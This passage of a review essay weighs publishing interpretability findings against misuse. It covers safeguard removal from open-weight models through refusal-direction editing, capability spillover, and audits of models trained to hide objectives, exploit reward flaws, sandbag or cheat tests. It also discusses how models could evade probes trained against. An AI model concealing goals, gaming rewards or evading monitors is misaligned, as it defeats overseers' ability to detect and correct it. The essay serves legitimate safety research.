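Franco and colleagues use this comparison to assess whether their method could help someone disable a safety circuit in an open-weight model. They argue that simpler attacks, either retraining the model or editing its weights directly, are already the main threat, and that their method doesn't materially increase the risk.

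That judgement is fair for a method of tracing circuits in small models, but it doesn't hold for every finding. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered by the technique that followed the refusal finding, up from about 600 in 2024. They now outnumber the site's models whose safeguards were removed in other ways. The technique's popularity suggests that the finding gave people something retraining didn't. The technique is also a form of weight editing, so one of the "simpler attacks" that make later interpretability work look harmless came from interpretability research.

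The count doesn't measure how much harm the finding caused. Without it, some of the people who uploaded these models would have retrained them instead, and a model that never refuses also has legitimate uses, such as security research. The finding came out in 2024, but according to the story, removing safeguards became dramatically easier only in recent months, in large part because new software automates the work. Publication made the technique possible, and toolmakers later made it usable by people without expertise. So the third step of the misuse argument, in which publication spreads the ability, can take a couple of years and a good deal of engineering by other people.

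In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor the risk and act on it. A finding about an open-weight model's internals is of little use for altering the model without the weights. It would be odd to allow the release of the weights but prohibit a description of them, unless the description made misuse much easier. However, the conclusion is two years old and predates most of the growth in altered models.

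The marginal risk of a finding could also rise if developers made safeguards that resisted retraining, because retraining would no longer be an easy alternative for attackers. O'Brien and colleagues are working on such safeguards by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Filtering also helps against attackers who use interpretability, because disabling a mechanism that withholds knowledge is pointless if the model doesn't have the knowledge.

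### Withholding findings without restricting research

Barez and colleagues accept much of the misuse argument, so they advise researchers to withhold some analyses of safety-critical behaviour. Their examples of dual use go beyond refusal. A method for correcting a false fact stored in a model can also insert one, and a steering vector can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it. When an analysis exposes a failure in a deployed model, they want researchers to help the developer fix it before publishing.

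They still oppose restrictions on the research. They argue that better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders, and that open publication lets outsiders check results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They put part of the burden on developers, who they say should use several independent safeguards and test them against adversaries assumed to know exactly how the safeguards work, so that protection doesn't depend on keeping research secret.

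The advice to fix first and publish later suits closed models best, because the developer can update the service for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model or ensure that each is updated. Fixes are therefore least reliable for the models whose internals outsiders can alter. A researcher who finds a serious weakness in one of these models may have to choose whether to publish or withhold it.

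Researchers who assess their own papers mostly conclude that the risk of misuse is small or acceptable. *Dissecting the Black Box* judges that the benefits of transparency outweigh the danger of evasion, and recommends that developers test and monitor for evasion. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tests claims about what attention heads do, names dual use as its main negative impact, because better ways of locating a mechanism could help someone target a weakness. It therefore reports aggregate results on simple tasks and a small model, and releases no harmful prompts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states, in response to a conference checklist question about misuse, that its model isn't high-risk.

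These answers are plausible for the work they cover. Tracing how GPT-2 picks a name in a sentence, for example, gives an attacker very little help. But the authors are judging their own work, one paper at a time. A method that gives an attacker almost nothing by itself can become useful once others improve it and package it as software, and no author is well placed to foresee that.

### The missing evidence on closed models

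Criminals use open-weight models without safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies such models and cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on them. These models include some that people altered by retraining, so the cases don't show how much of the crime depended on interpretability. There is even less evidence about individual users, because they run the models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask. The examples in the WYSU story are anecdotal.

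None of these works documents a case in which someone used a published finding about a closed model's internals to misuse the deployed model. Barez and colleagues class malicious use of interpretability as a current risk. They give the example of attackers using published editing methods to put false information into deployed models, but this is a type of attack, not a recorded incident.

The lack of documented cases of misuse is only weak evidence that publishing interpretability findings is safe. Outsiders can't map a closed model in detail without its developer's help, so attackers have had little material to work from. An attacker who did use a paper would have no reason to say so, and the developer might see only a series of strange requests.

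Researchers could measure how much a finding helps attackers, much as they measure how much extra information explanations leak. They would give two groups the same access to a closed model, show the finding to only one, and compare how often each group got past the safeguard. The developer would have to agree to the test and confirm that the finding was accurate, since a failed attack might otherwise mean only that the finding was wrong.

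## Does publication speed up AI capabilities or help models resist inspection?

Most people who read interpretability papers don't want to attack models, but many of them build models, and what they learn about one network may help them make the next one more powerful. Some AI safety researchers therefore worry that publishing their work advances *capabilities* (what AI systems can do) more than *alignment* (the effort to make those systems behave as people intend). If they are right, publishing a finding could do harm even if it didn't help attackers.

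### A proposal to publish selectively

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the arguments for and against publication in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two forums for AI safety researchers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that traces features and circuits inside a network.

Their first argument for publishing is that alignment is difficult. If solving it requires many people to combine partial results, private documents slow them down and shut out newcomers without the right contacts. Publications also help researchers get jobs and grants, and they bring in academics who had never heard of the field. Researchers check their findings more carefully when they expect outsiders to read them, and some of those readers send corrections.

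Hobbhahn and Chan then list three ways in which the same publications could advance capabilities:

- A finding could improve a model directly. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, though one had cost almost nothing in performance.
- A finding could give someone else an idea for a better model. They knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that this had happened.
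- Tools could speed up ordinary development. A team that can see whether a model has learned a concept can correct its training sooner.

They point out that most advances in AI have come from high-level ideas plus trial and error, while detailed knowledge of how networks work has contributed very little. But they don't find this very reassuring, because they think a tool's value for capabilities probably rises in proportion to its value for alignment, and the tools may just not have been good enough yet to help with either.

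They also expect a few findings to have most of the effect. Their example is *superposition*, the way networks pack several concepts into the same neurons. Someone who fully understood it might make language models much easier to interpret and also cut the computing they need tenfold. A researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has therefore learned little about whether a major one would be safe, and nobody can withdraw a finding once others have read it.

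They propose *differential publishing*, in which the audience depends on how much a finding could advance capabilities. Findings with high potential go first to a small circle of trusted people and organisations as a private document, while those with low potential are shared openly through forum posts, preprints and conferences. They consider fundamental insights the riskiest, because these could change how developers design or train models. They see less risk in probes and other detection methods, and very little in a paper that identifies another circuit. They advise researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior, and tell beginners not to worry much about a first project.

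The proposal depends on someone recognising a dangerous finding before it is public, and the people they consulted disagreed about whether that effort was worthwhile. A contributor who gave only the name Richard thought researchers should publish almost everything, because he considered many other risks more worrying. Stephen Casper, the lead author of the paper on black-box audits, thought it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish. He also noted that making a model more interpretable usually makes it perform worse, which would make such work especially safe to share. Another contributor cared more about the field's incentives, and wanted researchers to gain status for understanding models rather than for improving them.

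### Soares's case for closing some research

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, went further in a separate forum post as So8res. He supports interpretability research and considers it some of the best work that many people can do step by step, but he worries about what happens if it succeeds.

Soares guesses that the field isn't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, so he thinks it should grow for now, and secrecy would hinder that. But he expects that work toward an understanding deep enough to make advanced AI safe would produce serious capability gains first. Researchers would therefore have to start working in private at some point before they reached their goal.

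He would like a network across organisations whose members share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepts that keeping findings private would slow the research. He also accepts that open publication could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome even if it brought powerful AI sooner, though he suspects it wouldn't in practice. He thinks stopping the open publication of direct capabilities research is much more important.

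It is hard to know when to start keeping findings private. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected that researchers would often not learn which insights mainly helped capabilities until years after publishing them. If so, a rule to go private once the work becomes dangerous would take effect too late. Going private early avoids this, but it gives up the growth that Soares wants the field to have while it is still harmless.

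It is also unclear who would be in the network. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, was trying to build more capable models. Including such companies would give the insights to some of the people best placed to use them to advance capabilities, but the network would lose much of the field's expertise if it left those companies out.

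James Payor, who favoured restricting publication, suggested keeping findings within a single research group, holding workshops by invitation, or building a website where authors choose their readers and readers promise not to use the work to advance capabilities without permission. He admitted he couldn't picture the website working. A contributor to the original post, listed only as Lucius, wanted researchers to start using non-disclosure agreements early, including ones that rely on honour rather than law, so that they would already be in the habit when they needed them.

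### Three replies

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought they had overcomplicated a simple choice. The commenter argued that sharing a finding should help interpretability proportionally more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities. A new paper saves a month for every interpretability researcher and for one in 100 capabilities researchers. Each field gains 100 months of work, which is about 8% of a year's total effort in interpretability but less than 0.1% in capabilities.

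This is a good argument for publishing an ordinary paper. It works less well for the rare finding that changes how everyone builds models, because such a finding might make every large training run cheaper, rather than just saving a month of work for one in 100 capabilities researchers.

A mathematician at the University of Melbourne added that academics who could do interpretability research could also do capabilities research, and that they will publish one or the other. Recruiting them into interpretability may therefore reduce capabilities research, even if some of what they publish is useful for both. But they would probably choose the most prestigious topics, which worried Payor because much of the prestige in AI comes from people who work on capabilities.

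Lucius doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of progress. He thought alignment would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write, by hand and without training, one that performed about as well as GPT-2. Someone who could do that would probably also see how to build much better models, since developers arrived at current designs largely by guesswork. A commenter compared this understanding to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

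If this is right, publishing only the findings that favour alignment won't work for the deepest insights. Secrecy isn't necessarily better, because withholding an insight that helps both alignment and capabilities also withholds the help with alignment. The outcome depends on which field needs the insight more. One researcher argued that alignment is harder and has fewer people, so capabilities would benefit first. Another replied that an easier problem usually has several solutions already, so one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard problem could matter a great deal. Neither the participants nor I found a way to settle this in the abstract.

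A forum member who posts as 1a3orn argued that much of interpretability consists of building tools, rather than searching for one big insight. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with the software libraries that developers use to train networks. A tool that only a trusted circle could use would miss most of those improvements, so secrecy does more harm to a tool than it would to a theory.

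1a3orn conceded that widely used interpretability tools would probably advance capabilities too, but said that a world in which capabilities arrived six months sooner and every developer routinely looked inside their models seemed better than one with neither. The six-month figure is a guess, as is another commenter's suggestion that publication norms and similar guidelines could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%.

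The point about tools applies less to findings. An insight into why one architecture works better than another can help someone who reads it once, and a small group can develop it without thousands of testers.

### Architectures inspired by interpretability

The clearest cases of capabilities research that drew on interpretability are H3, a language model design from December 2022, and its successor Hyena. The papers on both credit Anthropic's research on *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Someone designing a replacement for attention can use this research to identify a specific ability the replacement has to match.

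H3 replaces most of the attention in a language model with a component called a state space model, which scales better to long texts. For a text of n tokens, the computation grows in proportion to n² with attention and n log n with a state space model. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore multiplies the computation by 10,000 with attention, but only by about 170 with a state space model.

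That saving follows from the mathematics of the new component, and state space models existed before H3, so it doesn't measure what the induction-head research contributed. Measuring that would require knowing how long the designers would have taken to reach the same result without the research, which an acknowledgement in a paper can't show.

H3 was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post. Later in 2023, Chan said that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or remained useful as models grew. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. Few new ideas in AI last, so when one credited to interpretability fails, that is only weak evidence that interpretability is harmless, and a single success could have a very large effect.

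Chan's assessment is three years old, and outsiders would struggle to update it. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep details of their models' designs secret, so a finding could have influenced a model's design without anyone outside the company knowing.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, makes a much stronger claim for the field's influence. It credits sustained study of attention, including work on unusually large values and on *attention sinks* (tokens that draw far more attention than their content seems to justify), with "numerous fundamental improvements". But it counts informal analysis guided by intuition and experiment as interpretability. Engineers have always examined their models this way, and restricting it would restrict most machine learning research. Hobbhahn and Chan meant something narrower, taking trained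 networks apart to find their mechanisms, and that work has led to far fewer documented improvements.

Interpretability could become more attractive to developers as models grow. A commenter on Soares's post, reporting a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, observed that trial and error is more expensive for larger models. A developer who can afford only a few large experiments has more reason to study why the last one worked. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* goes further and treats it as obvious that the field will advance capabilities faster than safety. *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI systems might use interpretability tools to improve themselves. Both claims are predictions, and neither H3 nor Hyena is an example of what they describe.

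### Interpretability as a training method

Since 2026, the debate has had to take account of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability as a way to make models better. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, it announced $150 million in new funding, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, to develop what it calls *intentional design*. Developers normally train a model on large amounts of data and check whether its overall scores improve. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to detect a particular behaviour inside the model, change the parts responsible for it, and give the model more detailed feedback about what it got right or wrong.

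Its main example is *hallucination*, when a language model states false information as fact. Goodfire reports that it halved one model's hallucinations by using interpretability in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

Unlike H3's acknowledgement of induction heads, this is a measured gain. But the figure is the company's own, from an announcement meant to attract customers and staff. Halving the hallucination rate could also mean a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Measuring what interpretability added would require training two copies of the same model with the same data and computing, and giving only one feedback from its internals. If ordinary training alone cut hallucinations by 45%, interpretability would have added little.

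It is also debatable whether fewer hallucinations count as progress in capabilities or in safety. A medical chatbot that invents fewer facts is both safer for a doctor to use and a better product. One participant in the earlier debate proposed measuring general performance and safety performance separately whenever someone tests a method. In Goodfire's case, that would mean checking whether the model also improved at tasks unrelated to hallucination. A method that made models more truthful without changing their other abilities would give little reason for secrecy.

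The objection to this kind of training is that it can make the tool that guides it less reliable. Suppose a probe reads a model's activations and flags likely hallucinations, and the model gets a lower reward whenever the probe flags an answer. The model can earn more reward either by making fewer things up or by producing false statements with activations that the probe doesn't recognise. The probe flags fewer answers in both cases, so the developer needs a separate check, such as comparing the answers with known facts.

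In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan worried that developers would train models against published deception tests until the models passed them but still deceived people in ways the tests didn't cover. They recommended keeping some safety evaluations in reserve. A contributor to their post nevertheless wanted researchers to try using interpretability in training, partly to find out whether doing so would break the tools and leave failures that were harder to see.

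Goodfire offers both monitoring of deployed models and new ways to train models, so it has to keep monitoring separate from training. A monitor that reads an internal signal used in training provides weaker evidence than one that reads a separate signal. The company's hallucination figure doesn't show whether the signal stayed reliable. Testing that would require a new probe and an independent count of false statements.

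The objection supports a narrower kind of confidentiality than Soares proposed. A developer or outside evaluator could publish how a class of probes works but withhold the particular probes and test questions it plans to use for a final check. This would keep other developers from training on them, but a developer that holds them could still do so.

The situation has changed since the original debate, which was mostly about whether safety researchers should let capabilities researchers read their work. A company like Goodfire does both kinds of research, so it already has the findings. If it publishes nothing, it can still use them to improve its customers' models, but outside researchers lose the chance to check whether its methods work. Secrecy would also slow down its competitors, which would help the company commercially but wouldn't obviously improve safety.

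### Models that learn from published findings

Hobbhahn and Chan also mention that future models may read the research about them. A model that learned how researchers inspect its internals might, in theory, become harder to inspect. They considered this much less important than the effect on capabilities, and it remains conjecture, because knowing how a probe works doesn't by itself let a model control the activations the probe reads. Developers could keep such texts out of the training data, which would make a model less likely to know the details while still letting people read them. But filters miss copies and summaries, and a model that can search the web could find the texts later. A model can also learn to avoid a probe without reading about it, if training rewards it for doing so, and filtering doesn't prevent that.

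## What do safety researchers gain from access, and what only from publication?

A developer that wants outside help with safety can let a few chosen people examine a model's internals, or it can publish what it has found there. The lender in the credit-score example could show its weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could check whether deducting 40 points per missed payment is fair. Suppose, though, that a statistician at another bank knows that the credit agency's records count some missed payments twice. The lender would never have thought to hire her, but if it published its formula, she could see that the error was lowering people's scores by 40 points.

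People who argue for openness often count the benefits of access and publication together. But the lender can get the auditor's help while keeping every finding confidential, so the case for publication has to rest on the benefits to people like the statistician.

### What black-box tests miss

The best-known argument for access comes from Casper and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that black-box testing can't support a rigorous audit. There are so many possible inputs that an auditor who can only send prompts may never try the one that triggers a hidden behaviour. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them.

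White-box access lets auditors do more than interpretability. They can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, or retrain the model to see whether it has harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one retraining method that can reveal a behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. But the auditor needs examples of the kind of behaviour they suspect, and the researchers haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

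Casper and colleagues also recommend *outside-the-box access* to information about how a developer built and uses a model, including its training data, code and internal test results. An auditor with the training data can trace a bias to its source, which may be impossible with the weights alone.

This argument is mainly about which techniques each kind of access makes possible. Since 2025, several teams have measured how much auditors find with those techniques.

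### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers measure this with an *auditing game*. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Marks and others ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

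The game showed that people can find an objective that a model won't admit to. But we can't tell from the number of successful teams whether they succeeded because of access to the model's internals or to its training data, and four teams are too few to rule out skill or luck as the explanation.

Access to a model's training data probably helps researchers a lot in some cases. Sheshadri and colleagues, following Marks and others, planted some behaviours by training models on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. Someone who could search those documents would only have to read a few to learn what the model was hiding, and wouldn't need a feature dictionary.

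To separate the effects of the two kinds of access, researchers would have to give some teams only the internals, some only the training data, some both and some neither, with several teams in each group. The result would matter for confidentiality because training data can contain personal records and commercial secrets, so a developer might want to let an auditor read activations but not the data. If most of the benefit came from the data, this arrangement would protect the developer's secrets but leave the auditor with little chance of finding anything.

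Another auditing game from 2025 supports Casper and colleagues more directly. Taylor and others asked auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and found that black-box access wasn't enough.

Games with human auditors are slow to run, and no one who has learned the answer can play the same game again. So researchers have started replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can audit a model many times from scratch.

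### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for such agents to audit, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or descriptive documents, then used either a weaker or a stronger kind of training to stop the model from confessing.

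The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Successful audits |
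|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

No tool that used the model's internals did as well as the best black-box tools. The five white-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference with models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. With models that had received the stronger training, the agent did three to four points worse using white-box tools than using chat alone.

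Sparse autoencoders, networks researchers use to find features, gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. They did help with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. In one version of the model with this bias, the agent found it in one of 16 audits using chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which had detected features for AI governance and criticism of government. But with two of the black-box tools, the agent found the bias in 15.

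The low scores were partly due to how the agent used what it saw. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human programmer might have followed up on the clue. The scores therefore measure the tools as used by one fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may close some of the gap.

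The scoring was also generous. If an auditor gave a developer ten suspicions and nine were wrong, the developer would have a lot of checking to do.

Outside auditors would still need special access to use the three best tools in AuditBench. These tools don't use the model's internals, but they require ways of prompting it that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. A developer could provide these functions without revealing any activations, so a company worried about its secrets would give up little.

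### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be easier to see inside a model than one that arose by itself. When researchers train a model on a narrow set of examples, the new behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt. An auditor can list the concepts active before the model answers and look for any that don't fit the prompt.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that no one had planted. In one example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2. Rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to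 "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some tests, Opus saw only the conversation. In others, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- an *activation oracle*, a second language model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations
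- a *natural-language autoencoder*, which writes a description of an activation
- a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature

None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. The researchers got the same result with a second target model, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus.

The tools did affect Opus's predictions, but they misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. For Gemma's mistake, the equivalent would be output that mentioned the word "max" and number ranges, which Opus could have learned from reading the conversation. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

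Barez and colleagues cite this study by Karvonen and colleagues as evidence that current tools give interpretability agents no clear gains, which is a bit broader than what the study tested. Its agent had to predict the effect of an edit rather than search for a hidden objective, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the same kinds of tool had clearly helped in earlier auditing games. They also barred the agent from changing the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

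In practice, an auditor who can send prompts would make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that can't be settled this way, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Poor results on questions with known answers suggest that the tools may also fail on these harder ones, but don't prove it.

### When the model won't explain itself

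The benchmark *Pando* (2026) suggests when a model's internals might be worth examining. It compares tools under three conditions, in which a model gives honest explanations of its behaviour, misleading ones or none. When the explanations were honest, prompting the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. White-box access helped only when the tool isolated the features that affected the decision.

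*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports on medical models with planted biases. An auditing agent without internal tools did much better when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (the correlation was 0.79). All three white-box tools helped the agent find racial biases, but steering made the agent worse at finding an age bias.

A model's internals may be most useful when the model hides its reasons, but that is also when an auditor is least able to check a tool's output. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that current oracles are right only some of the time and don't reliably estimate how confident an auditor should be in an answer.

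These results weaken the claim that an audit needs interpretability tools, but they weaken less the claim that it needs more than ordinary prompting. Taylor and others' auditors failed with only black-box access, and none of these benchmarks measures the value of reading the training data. Whatever terms the developer sets, an auditor who can choose between several kinds of access is better placed than one who gets only a feature dictionary.

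### How other organisations tested attribution graphs

The auditors in these experiments could do all of their work under a confidentiality agreement. The benefits of publication come from people the developer didn't select, and the history of attribution graphs shows what those people can contribute and where they get stuck.

Ameisen and colleagues published the method in March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs on open-weight models. In August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode wrote a joint account of their attempts to repeat and extend the work. Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) presented that account to users of Neuronpedia, a public website for studying models' internals. EleutherAI had written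 its own version of the software, and Goodfire had built another for internal use.

In their joint account, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these teams reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. Gemma-2 2B, for example, also used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, alongside a direct path that skipped it.

The researchers also found problems with attribution graphs. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task showed no helix, only features that acted like entries in a lookup table, each covering particular combinations of numbers. The graphs can therefore reproduce a model's answers while misrepresenting how the model organises information. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but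 doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, the error terms were so large that the researchers couldn't trace the important steps.

The teams also reported a failed attempt to improve the method. They trained the replacement model for GPT-2 further to match the original's outputs more closely. This cut the difference between the two models' outputs from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the share of the computation that the graphs captured fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Anyone considering the same idea now knows to try something else first.

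Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* revisited how GPT-2 continues the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, which Hanna and others had studied in 2023. Goodfire found some features that responded only to starting years close to 11, others that favoured large numbers whatever the year, and one that favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. These findings differed somewhat from the earlier explanation. Hanna, the first author of the 2023 paper, helped write the joint account that reports the difference.

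But nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are private. The replications tested the method on other models, which required a description of the method and some software. The teams could compare their results with the published findings about Haiku, but Anthropic could have kept the rest of those findings private without preventing most of this work.

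### Negative results from outsiders and insiders

Outsiders can also test a published tool and find that it doesn't help much. The sparse autoencoders that did poorly in AuditBench were Goodfire's. The company had released them for anyone to use with Llama 3.3 70B, so Sheshadri and colleagues could test them without an invitation. The autoencoders sometimes found relevant features that the auditing agent failed to use, so the result doesn't show that they describe the model badly, only that a technically sound autoencoder may still be of little use to an auditor.

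Researchers have similarly scrutinized tools that translate activations into sentences. Barez and colleagues explain that such a tool may reconstruct the model's input text and then infer an explanation from that text alone. They cite two 2026 studies, by Li and others and by Jakkli and others, which found this failure to be severe and common in existing tools. A developer that relied on its own activation reader could easily miss the problem, because a good explanation inferred from the text looks just like a correct reading of the activations.

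However, the people who made a tool are sometimes the ones who test it most thoroughly. Adam Karvonen was first author of the paper that introduced activation oracles, and then led the study in which the oracles didn't help. Samuel Marks, who led the hidden-objective experiment, supervised that study and also co-wrote AuditBench. This kind of self-correction can happen inside a single organisation, and to some extent it did here.

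Publication still helped later research. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reused tests from the original oracle paper, changed the training recipe and added checks for obviously invented answers. Karvonen co-wrote both papers, so the newer one isn't purely the work of outsiders, but its team has released its tests for others to use.

Readers can sometimes correct a claim without access to the model being studied. Fraser-Taliente and others published four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder revealed the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to Opus without mentioning the cause, and Opus could guess the cause in every case. Anyone with the paper and a chatbot could have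 run this check. The autoencoder may have been right each time, but these examples aren't good evidence that researchers needed it.

### Three explanations of the same small networks

The clearest sequence of corrections concerns *group operations*, which combine two elements of a set to give a third under a few rules. One example is addition on a clock face, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Another is shuffling cards, where two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some other single shuffle.

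Small neural networks can learn these operations, but not necessarily the way a person would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned clock-style addition using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. When a solution is that strange, a first explanation can easily fit the evidence and still be incomplete.

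That is what happened with group operations more generally. As described earlier, Chughtai and others published an explanation of these operations in 2023, and Stander and others (2024) and then Wu and others (2025) corrected it.

These networks are so small that critics can train their own copies and examine every weight. Critics of a finding about a closed commercial model have only the paper, so they can question the reasoning or try the method on another model but can't repeat the experiment. Mistakes in such a finding are therefore less likely to be corrected after publication than mistakes in one about an open-weight model, unless the developer gives some critics access to the closed model.

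### What survives restricted sharing

The main benefit of access is finding faults so that the developer can fix them, which doesn't require publication. An auditor can find a model's hidden objective, report it privately and check the repair.

Restricted sharing can also catch mistakes in the developer's analysis, but this depends on choosing the right people. Suppose a developer gives a flawed explanation of a model to five auditors with full access, each with a 30% chance of noticing the flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the developer instead publishes the explanation and 200 qualified readers check it independently, each has only a 2% chance because they can't examine the model, but the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%.

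On these numbers, five well-equipped auditors do nearly as well as 200 readers. But the calculation assumes that the auditors miss different things. If they all trained in the same place and trust the same tools, they may all miss the same thing, and their combined chance of success falls back towards 30%. This is a real concern in interpretability, a small field in which the same names appear on many papers. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing auditors with different methods, including some who doubt that its tools work, but it can't choose people whose relevant knowledge it doesn't know about.

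Some benefits disappear almost entirely when sharing is restricted. Outsiders can't use a method on their own models if they haven't read about it, and other teams will waste time repeating failures that nobody reported.

The public also loses the ability to judge an audit. If a company announces that outside experts found no hidden objective, readers need to know whether those experts saw the weights, read the training data or only used a chat window. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should disclose their access and methods for this reason. Auditors can usually do so without revealing what they found inside the model.

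Researchers can partly make up for secrecy about deployed models by publishing work on models that nobody uses. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their models, along with the agent and the scoring system, so outsiders can test any auditing tool on known, planted faults. The release doesn't expose any deployed model's safeguards or any customer's data. But Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that a tool can succeed on planted faults and fail on natural ones, so public test models can't fully replace published evidence about the models people use.

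## When does disclosure help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a finding can bring help from people the developer would never have thought to invite, but attackers can read it too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh these effects. It responds to a dispute that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing its larger GPT-2 language models for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews.

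Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing for other benefits, such as scientific or economic ones.

### What attackers and defenders gain

A publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have got the knowledge some other way, such as by working it out themselves, hearing it from other attackers, or reading it in another team's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore that last possibility. If every team assumed that a rival would soon publish the same result, every team would publish, so each should make the decision it would want the whole field to make.

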